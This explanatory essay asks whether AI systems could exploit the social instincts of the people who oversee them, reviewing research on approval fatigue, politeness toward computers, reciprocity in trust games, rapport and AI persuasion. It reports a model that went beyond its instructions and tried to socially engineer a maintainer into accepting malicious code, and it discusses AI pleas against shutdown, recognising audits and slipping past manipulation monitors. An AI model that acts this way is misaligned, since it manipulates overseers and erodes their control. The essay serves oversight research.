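# Can AI exploit the social instincts of the people who oversee it?

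## What are social instincts, and why would they matter to someone overseeing an AI?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does, check it, and overrule it when something looks wrong. An overseer is anyone whose judgement serves as a check on an AI system. Regulators and AI companies both rely heavily on human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on a machine, and be able to intervene, reverse a decision or disregard an output.

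Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that reply to text with fluent text. Overseers have a lifetime of practice at judging conversation partners, nearly all of it with people. They trust a warm colleague sooner than a cold one, return favours, and go easier on someone who pleads. "Social instincts" is a loose name for these habits. Social cues trigger them. A social cue is a feature of behaviour, such as warmth, attentiveness or a favour, from which people infer what a partner is like.

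If an AI system's output can supply a cue that triggers a social instinct, the person overseeing it might approve something that the evidence alone would not justify. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen called influence over people a "weak link" in other dangers, including loss of control over AI and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Many of the barriers against those outcomes depend on a person's ability to refuse approval.

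### Four jobs

The most common oversight job is approving an AI agent's actions. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. At some steps the software pauses and shows the user a request, such as to delete a set of files, which the user allows or refuses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

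Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic had a product decision to justify, since it was replacing the requests with an automated check by default, but that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the same weakness as "approval fatigue". Anthropic's explanation is habit, which doesn't involve charm, so anyone who wants to show that rapport swayed an approver has to show an effect beyond the rate at which tired approvers accept requests anyway.

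Some people oversee a model by rating its answers. Developers show them two or more answers, ask which is better, and use their choices to train the model further. A single choice has little effect, but together the choices shape how the model behaves with everyone else. Raters see the model's tone directly, and nothing stops it from influencing their choices.

Auditors examine a model for faults, before or after release, and report what they find. They run tests and read logs. They may also talk with the model at length and ask about its own conduct, which puts them in much the same position as someone interviewing a job candidate.

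Some overseers can suspend a system or switch it off for good. This decision is rare, the stakes are high, and the system can appear to have something to lose, so a plea from it would matter most in this job.

Trust matters in all four jobs before anyone makes a decision, because it affects how closely people look. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how much they oversaw an agent varied with risk, the importance of the task, time pressure and trust.

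### Why these habits served people well

Trust saves people the work of checking everything they are told. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so someone who insisted on checking everything would give up most of what there is to learn. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable and well-intentioned the other party is.

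Rapport is a feeling of mutual understanding and liking between two parties in conversation. People who have it talk more freely and misunderstand each other less. It is also some evidence of how someone will treat you, since a person who has taken the trouble to understand you and seems to like you probably has some reason to keep treating you decently.

Sympathy is concern at another's distress, strong enough to make a person help or hold back. Acting on it can also benefit the helper through reputation, since people who help strangers tend to get help from others who have seen or heard of it.

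Reciprocity is the tendency to return a benefit, even one we didn't ask for. In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan had an accomplice, "Joe", join each participant in a supposed study of art appreciation and later ask them to buy raffle tickets. People who liked Joe more bought more tickets, unless he had first brought them a soft drink, in which case liking him didn't predict how many they bought. The sense of debt influenced them regardless of liking, which is a reason to consider reciprocity and rapport separately when studying how an AI system's helpfulness affects an overseer.

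Of the four habits, reciprocity has the clearest mathematics. Suppose two people meet repeatedly. At each meeting either can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, and after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they meet again, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings in all. Two people who go on returning help for help each earn *b* − *c* per meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat who takes the first favour and gives nothing back earns *b* once and then nothing, because the partner stops helping. Cooperation beats cheating when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is larger than *b*, and that simplifies to

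*w* > *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3, cooperation can last when the chance of meeting again is above one third. When that chance is one half, the pair can expect two meetings, and a cooperator gets 4 points in total while a cheat gets 3. When it is one fifth, they can expect 1.25 meetings, and a cooperator gets 2.5 points, which is less than the cheat's 3.

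Some of the model's assumptions fail or become doubtful when one partner is an AI system. In the model, the helper gives something up, which is part of why a favour is evidence about the person who does it. A language model that adds an unrequested summary to its answer gives up nothing comparable. The two parties must also meet again and remember each other, but not all AI products keep notes between sessions, and the developer may swap in a different language model overnight under the same name. Withdrawing help must hurt the cheat, and it is far from clear that a user's coldness hurts an AI system. Finally, each party in the model bears the loss from its own favours, whereas an overseer who rewards a helpful agent by approving a risky command is risking something that belongs to an employer or the public.

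So the trade-off that made it worthwhile for people to return each other's favours gives an overseer little reason to return an agent's. The overseer may feel the urge to do so anyway, and how strongly people respond socially to machines has to be settled by experiment.

Scholars disagree about how much people inherit their social instincts and how much they learn them. Evolutionary biologists model reciprocity as something natural selection can favour, while many social psychologists describe it as a norm that societies teach. The distinction makes no difference for oversight, because an approver who learned the habit in childhood has it as surely as one who was born with it.

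### How watchful are people?

People don't simply believe whoever is nice to them. If they did, con artists would succeed far more often. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which means monitoring the risk that others are misinforming them. They define vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with ordinary trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians don't fear collisions because everyone is tracking everyone else at a low level, mostly without noticing.

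On this account, a good informant has to be both competent and benevolent, and people attend to both from early in life. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before and who seemed kind. Adults weigh motives too. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn that a private sponsor paid for it.

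But calibrating trust carefully takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged the trustworthiness of a face after a tenth of a second, and their judgments correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. This shows that the impression forms quickly, but not that it is accurate. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that people can present themselves as trustworthy when they aren't.

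In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication scholar Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them, without even thinking to doubt it, unless something triggers suspicion. He considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would break down without such trust. But it also means that people believe a liar who gives them no cause for suspicion.

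People are poor at detecting lies. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, summarises a meta-analysis of 206 experiments in which people judged statements as true or false without aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. These people knew that lying was the subject. When nobody has raised the possibility of lying, accuracy at catching lies in real time "approaches zero", according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary that argues from Levine's theory.

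Sperber and colleagues reply to at least part of this case. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had shown people made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as though belief came first and doubt needed effort. Sperber and colleagues object that if such a sentence is false, nothing follows from that for anyone. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

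I don't think that refutes Levine, whose evidence is mostly of a different kind. But for someone approving an AI's requests, the two-hundredth request to run a shell command is much like the Monishna sentence, and a plan for the whole project is more like the one about Patrick. That would fit the gap between Anthropic's rejection rates of 3% and 39%, though the two kinds of request also differ in other ways.

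A rival to Levine's theory holds that people have no default towards belief and weigh whatever information they have by how telling it seems to them. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two theories and concludes that they make many of the same predictions about behaviour. They differ on why a pleasant manner is dangerous to an overseer. If Levine is right, it gives the overseer no reason to become suspicious, whereas in the rival theory the overseer does consider it as evidence but weighs it wrongly.

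An auditor's job is to doubt, but that role may not be enough to overcome the tendency to believe. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, from 1990, he and a colleague deliberately made some participants suspicious, and even those participants leaned towards belief.

### What a warm manner is worth as evidence

Whether an overseer is wrong to trust a partner more for being warm depends on how common warmth is among trustworthy and untrustworthy partners. If there are 50 of each, and 80% of the trustworthy ones and 20% of the untrustworthy ones have a warm manner, then 50 partners are warm and 40 of those are trustworthy. An overseer who knows only that a partner is warm should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the partner is trustworthy from 50% to 80%. In this case, the habit of trusting warm people is good inference.

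Now suppose the untrustworthy partners are AI systems that show the same warm manner 80% of the time. There are 40 warm partners of each kind, and the right figure after noticing the warmth is 40 out of 80. It has not moved from 50%. An overseer who carries over the old habit will still feel 80% sure, and those 30 points are what an untrustworthy system stands to gain. (If bad systems were warm more often than good ones, warmth ought to count against them.)

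The percentages are invented, but there is a serious argument that language models are closer to the second case than people are. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that humans are hard to fool, and Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts this when the speaker is human. People who sound confident and fluent damage their reputation if they turn out to be wrong. Developers train models towards what readers prefer, so, Kubsch argues, models sound trustworthy without the accountability that made confidence and fluency informative in human speakers.

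This theoretical paper overstates the case a little. Companies do stake their reputations on their models, and models build up track records that anyone can look up. But neither is tied to the particular friendly sentence an overseer is reading, which is as easy to produce when its claim is false as when it is true.

Something close to the worked example has happened in a labour market. In April 2023 the platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job advertisement. Until then, employers could learn something about an applicant from a well-tailored letter, because it took effort to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million letters from before and after the tool arrived, and found that the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant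 fell by 52%. The correlation fell within the first month, and fell further among experienced employers, who shifted their attention to workers' past record on the site. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to model a market where letters carry no information. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring.

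I think this is mildly good news about people. Employers stopped relying on a cue once it was no longer informative, even though they couldn't see who had used the tool. But they had two advantages that overseers often lack. They hired repeatedly and saw the finished work, whereas an overseer who approves a bad command may never find out. They also had another signal to use instead.

### Persuasion and manipulation

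Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair means or unfair, so an AI system that changes an overseer's mind has not necessarily done anything wrong. Suppose an agent requests write access to a database and points to the line of code that needs it. The approver can check whether that line really does. If the agent instead thanks the approver for their patience all afternoon and remarks how sad it would be to fail at the last step, the approver has nothing to check.

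The second request may be manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or getting round their reasoning, without giving reasons they can inspect. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each fits poorly with some familiar case. For example, nagging is hardly hidden, which is a problem for the idea that manipulation escapes the target's notice, and a charm offensive need not create any false belief, so it is hard to call trickery. The entry lists charm and guilt trips among typical tactics, and an earlier version also listed doing a small favour just before making a request.

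Many accounts of manipulation also require intent. This makes them hard to apply to AI, because training on human ratings can produce a friendly manner that no person or system planned to use on an overseer. A test of whether overseers are vulnerable should work without settling what the system intends.

### When is a social response exploitable?

A social response is exploitable when a cue triggers it, the cue is not a reliable sign of trustworthiness, and the response changes the overseer's decision.

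Suppose an agent has been friendly for three hours and then asks for permission to turn off a backup. The concern is that the approver will say yes when they would have refused the same request, with the same evidence, from an unfriendly agent. If the approver has read only a log of commands, they never saw the friendliness, so it couldn't have triggered their social instincts. If they warmed to the agent because it flagged its own mistakes all afternoon, and flagging mistakes does go with being reliable, the extra trust is at least partly warranted. If they like the agent but refuse anyway, as they would have refused a curt one, liking it changed nothing that matters for oversight.

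Each part needs its own kind of evidence. To test the trigger, an experimenter has to vary the cue and hold everything else fixed. To find out whether a cue tracks trustworthiness, someone has to compare how warm AI systems are with how reliable they are, which studying overseers cannot show. The third part requires measuring a decision, such as giving an approval or leaving a fault out of an audit report. Measuring how much people say they liked or trusted the system, or whether their opinions on an unrelated topic shifted, is not a substitute.

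## Do people treat machines as they treat people?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in each sentence and applied that word's rule, so someone who typed "I am unhappy" might be asked how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can answer almost any remark with a question without seeming ignorant.

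Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The story is famous, but it is limited evidence that she treated the program as a person, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. It is still relevant to oversight because she knew she was typing to a program, as an overseer nearly always does. The social responses that matter for oversight are those that persist when people know they are dealing with a machine, although a scammer can also use those that depend on mistaking it for a person.

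### Polite to a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others took experiments from social psychology and replaced one of the people with a computer. They concluded that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people apply social rules to computers even while agreeing that computers are not people and that the rules shouldn't apply.

Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People are usually kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Participants used a desktop computer that displayed 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. It showed everyone a score of eight correct answers and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the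 next room. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the average scores as 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The difference is more surprising because the program had no name or face and never used the word "I", but each group had only ten people.

B. J. Fogg and Nass tested reciprocity in 1997. Participants first worked on a task with a computer that was either helpful or unhelpful. Then either the same computer or a different one asked them to help it build a colour palette suited to human eyes. People who had received good help did more of this tedious work for the computer that had helped them than for a different one. The comparison was meant to rule out the simpler explanation that good help puts people in a generous mood, which would have made them just as helpful to either computer.

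In experiments Moon published in 2000, a computer asked people increasingly intimate questions. People disclosed more when the computer first offered something about itself. For example, it said it was rarely used at its full speed before asking about their biggest disappointment in life. Moon also had participants do a puzzle on paper after such an exchange and then look at 20 products, with half of the participants using the original computer and half using a different one. Those who went back to the original computer said they were more likely to buy. A stated intention to buy is closer to an oversight decision than a politeness rating is, though nobody had to spend any money.

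### Habit or make-believe?

Nass and Moon explained these results with the idea of mindlessness, which they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few features of a situation trigger a familiar script, and people stop noticing the features that don't fit. They thought computers triggered social scripts because they produced words, responded to what the user did, and did jobs that people normally do. Reeves and Nass also argued from evolution that for nearly all of human history only living things behaved socially, so it was safe to respond to social behaviour quickly and automatically, and a few decades of computing were too short to change that response. They wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which is close to Levine's view of how people treat each other's statements.

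Lombard and Xu name anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that aren't human, as the other prominent explanation, and argue that the two can be combined. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer gave a third explanation in 2023, that people knowingly play along. They argued that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as a child talks to a puppet while knowing whose hand is inside it.

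Which account is right matters for oversight, because people who are playing along can stop when the stakes rise, while people who are responding out of habit have to notice the habit first, which takes attention. In an experiment Eun-Ju Lee published in 2010, people liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more inclined to dismiss its answers. When Lee gave them a second task to do at the same time, the extra suspicion disappeared. So they could discount the flattery only when they had attention to spare, which someone who has been approving requests all afternoon may not have.

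### An effect that disappeared

If the evolutionary argument is right, thirty years of experience with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar tested this by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. The average score was 5.7 whether participants answered on the same computer or a different one. In the original study, answers had also varied less between people who answered on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar did not find that difference either.

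Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. That may be right, but Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation. People now assume that computers are connected, so the participants may have thought that the first machine would see what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The scores fit this explanation well. If politeness had vanished, both groups might have scored near 4.5, the level of the franker group in 1994, but both scored slightly above the polite group from that study. However, comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is crude, and the later students may have liked the tutor more.

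The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but did find one among older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51. Those are roughly the people who were students when Nass ran his experiments. This counts against the idea that the response is automatic in everyone. It also counts against the idea that everyone stops responding socially to a technology at the same time, since the older group has had more years to get used to computers.

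This evidence doesn't settle how people respond to language models. Chatbots have become far more fluent, while a desktop tutor that prints "this computer performed extremely well" is no more socially skilled than it was in 1994. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* nearly repeated a 2019 chatbot experiment and found that a humanlike conversational style still increased people's sense that someone was present. The effects were generally smaller than in the original, which suggests that familiarity weakens people's response to a chatbot's manner but doesn't remove it.

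### Returning a machine's favours

Games played for money test reciprocity more strictly, because participants earn less if they return a favour. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger et al., 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people, most of whom played a single round against either an anonymous person or an AI player.

In their Trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving each player with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for their partner. A second player who betrays gains 30 points, worth 60 cents, and the partner loses 70. After the first player cooperated, 75% of second players cooperated in return if that player was a person, compared with 34% if it was an AI. Distrust doesn't explain the gap, because participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often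 as a person (83% and 79%).

Cooperating in the Trust game can also be the first player's best selfish choice, so Karpus and colleagues designed another game in which the partner takes a risk with nothing extra to gain. The participant then either splits four stars evenly or keeps them all. When the partner was a person, 43% of participants split the stars, compared with 22% when the partner was an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which also found that people become more selfish and try to exploit the machine.

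This is compatible with Fogg and Nass's finding because the two studies make different comparisons. Fogg and Nass compared how people treated a computer that had helped them with how they treated a different computer, while Karpus and colleagues compared how people treated a computer with how they treated a person. People could reciprocate towards machines, but much less than towards other people. A third of the second players gave up 60 cents for the sake of an AI that had no use for money, but it is unclear whether they were returning its cooperation, since some people may just prefer an even split.

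The finding is reassuring for oversight, but less than it looks, because participants exploited the AI when they could profit from it. In a game called Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner also leaves the betrayer worse off, people cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person (80% and 86%, a difference small enough to be chance). An approver who clicks "allow" gives up nothing and usually avoids further reading. People's readiness to keep 60 cents from a machine is therefore weak evidence about whether they would refuse a helpful agent a favour when they lose nothing by granting it.

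The pattern also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 56% of second players there cooperated with an AI and 66% with a person, a gap that could be due to chance. Those who exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. An AI company with customers in both countries can't assume that users in Japan feel as little obligation to its products as users in the United States do.

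In both studies the AI players were silent. Each made a choice, with odds copied from human players, and the game ended. They weren't language models and couldn't remind anyone of favors they had done. The Japanese data also date from 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

### Closeness on fifteen minutes' acquaintance

Rapport has been tested in a better experiment. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions that invite them to open up. The 492 participants, students in Germany, answered either eight small-talk questions or eight "deep-talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. After each answer, they read their partner's. Before and after the exchange,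 they rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

Participants read replies written in advance instead of talking to a live partner. Six sets of replies came from students who had answered the questions in a laboratory, and six came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had asked in February 2024 to invent six students and answer for them. This gives the experiment unusual control, because people who believed different things about their partner read exactly the same words.

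Among participants who believed their partner was human, the model's deep-talk replies produced more closeness than the students' replies (4.48 against 3.85). In small talk the students' replies did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The model probably did better in deep talk because its answers were more revealing. Its answers scored 38 for self-disclosure and the students' scored 32, based on a count of words referring to the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. The researchers suggest that people hold back because a stranger might misuse what they say, a risk that did not apply to the characters PaLM 2 invented.

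The second part of the study tested the effect of the label, using deep talk only. People who believed they were talking to an AI reported an average closeness of 3.72 at the end, compared with 4.17 for those who believed they were talking to a person. They also wrote less, about 182 words against 198. Closeness rose by about one point in the AI-labelled groups and 1.2 points in the human-labelled ones. On those averages, more than half of the final gap existed before the personal questions began. Believing that the partner was an AI made people feel less close at the start and slowed the growth of closeness only a little.

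The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the statistics support. Under the AI label, average closeness comes to about 3.7 whether a person or the model wrote the replies, so the model's advantage does seem to disappear. But to show that the label removed the advantage, the study would need to find that it was reliably larger under the human label than under the AI label, and the test of that difference gave *p* = 0.155. If the label made no difference to the advantage, a gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time.

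The result is a poor measure of how far an overseer would be swayed, for two reasons. First, closeness rose even though the replies were fixed in advance, which suggests that much of the increase came from answering personal questions. Few approvers do that with a coding agent, though an auditor who interviews a model at length might come nearer to it. Second, closeness is a feeling, and the experiment can't show whether people who felt closer would also have decided differently. Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a money game, but 47% of participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse.

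### Less resistance to a machine

People can also be easier to influence when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, which were meant to move each participant towards the opposite view. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who believed they were talking to a person. They used "but" and "however" less, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

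Tomaino proposes that arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. People enjoy changing someone's mind, but they see an AI as having no real opinion or a fixed one, so they don't bother arguing with it. Three variations of the experiment support this. The AI's advantage shrank when the experimenters told participants that it could be persuaded, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

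Tormala and Lu explain a similar finding differently. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that they found people more receptive to opposing messages they believed came from an AI, because they considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. However, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which talking with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI.

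The variations Tomaino tested suggest which overseers this affects. The effect should be weaker for users who approve a coding agent's requests, because an approval request is nearly a one-way message and these users see every day that the agent drops its plan when they object. An auditor who asks a model to explain a suspicious action is in a real conversation, and may let a weak explanation pass because arguing with a program seems pointless. Tomaino's results suggest a simple remedy, which is to tell auditors to try to change the model's mind. This works on exercise routines, but it may not work on questions of safety.

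### What knowing takes away

Knowledge and experience seem to have weakened politeness toward machines more than other social responses, at least among young adults using a plain computer. This is mildly encouraging for raters, but evidence from chatbots is more relevant to their job than evidence from a desktop tutor, and it suggests that a humanlike style still has some effect.

People also feel indebted to machines, but less than they do to other people. When repaying the debt costs money, this feeling is much weaker among Americans than among Japanese participants. Guilt follows the same national pattern. A system's pleas not to be switched off rely on guilt or something like it, so the low American scores are a reason to doubt that such pleas work on everyone. The evidence is limited, though, because the AI players in those games never pleaded, and taking points from a player that has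 no use for them is a much milder act than shutting down a system despite its pleas.

Feelings of closeness persist better than other social responses when people know they are talking to a machine. People who believed, correctly or not, that they were exchanging confidences with an AI still felt closer to their partner after 15 minutes. Knowing that the partner is a machine therefore doesn't reliably stop an overseer from developing rapport with it, and in a long conversation this knowledge may even make them less resistant to its arguments.

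## How well can an AI model the person it is talking to, and does that give it more influence?

In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model on a cyber security challenge when the model went beyond its instructions. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the model used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go into the software, to accept malicious code.

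A persuader in that position would benefit from knowing what the maintainer cares about, predicting how they will react to a message, and choosing words that suit them. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. It can also be persuasive with very little ability in any of them.

### Finding out about someone

AISI has used a guessing game to test how well models find things out. A "detective" questions a "target" to learn a personal fact that the target is hiding, and the target may lie. AISI says its studies have shown that AI models can draw inferences about people.

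An auditor is sometimes in much the same position as the target, because an auditor who gives a model a fake opportunity to misbehave is hiding that it is a test. A model that is good at the guessing game may also be good at recognizing the test.

In ordinary use, people hide much less and reveal clues about themselves without being asked. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models worked out sensitive facts that people had never stated. It argues that such clues add up over many turns, so people struggle to anticipate what they are revealing. But people reveal far more about themselves when they discuss their mental health than when they give an AI a series of approvals.

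A persuader also needs to know what the other person wants and already believes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game to test whether a model can learn this and use it. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want.) The persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as how fast AI develops, how safe it is and how much the public trusts it. The target knows only some of these effects and at first prefers another proposal, say C. If it learns two particular facts, it switches to A, but if it learns everything, it prefers B. The persuader therefore has to choose which facts to disclose based on what the target wants and already knows.

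In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its assigned values. When persuaders could see the target's information and values, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of the time and human persuaders won 22%. When persuaders had to find these out for themselves, o3 won 6% and humans won 29%. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would have won at most about 10% of the time.

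So o3 could use a description of its target very well but couldn't put one together itself. In the harder version, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have been at a disadvantage because the program gave none of the hints a cooperative partner would give. They also tested a version of o3 from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

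### Predicting the reaction

Some evidence suggests that newer models keep track of what others are thinking. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 AI agents play two economic games against opponents of varying sophistication and compared them with 251 people. The agents, some of which ran on GPT-5, showed clear signs of reasoning about their opponents, though the results differed markedly by developer and model size. But the games have fixed rules and allow only a few moves, so an opponent is easier to predict than someone in conversation.

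*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict people's opinions after a conversation about an everyday problem. Each of 1,035 participants picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In some conditions, the researchers had given GPT-4o a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

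The models' predictions showed to some extent who would change their ratings and in which direction, but very little about how far. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which is well above chance and which Shen and colleagues call moderate. But GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, and those of the other three models by between 15.6 and 16.6. Participants' ratings moved up or down by about 15.8 points on average, so someone who predicted that nobody would change their mind would have been off by the same amount, and only GPT-4o clearly did better than that.

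Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores didn't help much. One model's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, while the others' stayed about the same or fell slightly. The models also read the whole conversation before predicting its result, which is easier than predicting a message's effect before sending it, as a persuader must. All four models are now old, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do.

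Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language on the same conversations. The scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general persuasiveness rating, which had a weak correlation of 0.14. A monitor that looks for manipulative phrases could therefore miss many conversations in which an overseer changed their mind.

### Choosing the words

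*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on what makes a model persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their view, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade. The difference was roughly 10 points for leading models.

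Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made models more persuasive. Post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Prompting, or changing the written instructions a model receives, increased it by up to 27%. The average gains, in points on the 100-point scale, were as follows.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
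| --- | --- |
| Choosing replies by their predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to provide new information, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies by their predicted effect, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Personalisation here means giving the model information about the person, which the researchers did in three ways. The simplest was to include the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it in the model's instructions. The other two used this material in training as well, along with nine further details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

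The gains from choosing replies are also evidence about modelling people. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the system produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This worked well on open models, so predicting reactions can make a system more persuasive. But the predictions came from what had worked on thousands of other people, and details about the individual added little to them. (The researchers also trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, which produced no reliable gain.)

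The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a conversation. Models may gain more than that by adapting to the person they are talking to, because even those without personal information could read everything the participant typed, and many people state their reasons when they argue about politics. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the participant's replies, but a conversation also has room for more factual claims, and the number of claims seems to be the main driver of persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

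Moore and colleagues' later experiments show that a model can persuade a target it knows little about. In the second experiment, people replaced the program and played a target with assigned values. When o3 had to find out what they knew and wanted, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won 51% of the time. Human persuaders won 34%, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of its games if it had sent the same messages to the program from the first experiment.

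The people almost never chose an option that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been. In about a fifth of games, they chose a different option from the program's that was equally good for them, given what they knew. When two options were tied, the program always kept its first preference. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may instead have gone along with what the persuader wanted when doing so didn't seem to leave them worse off.

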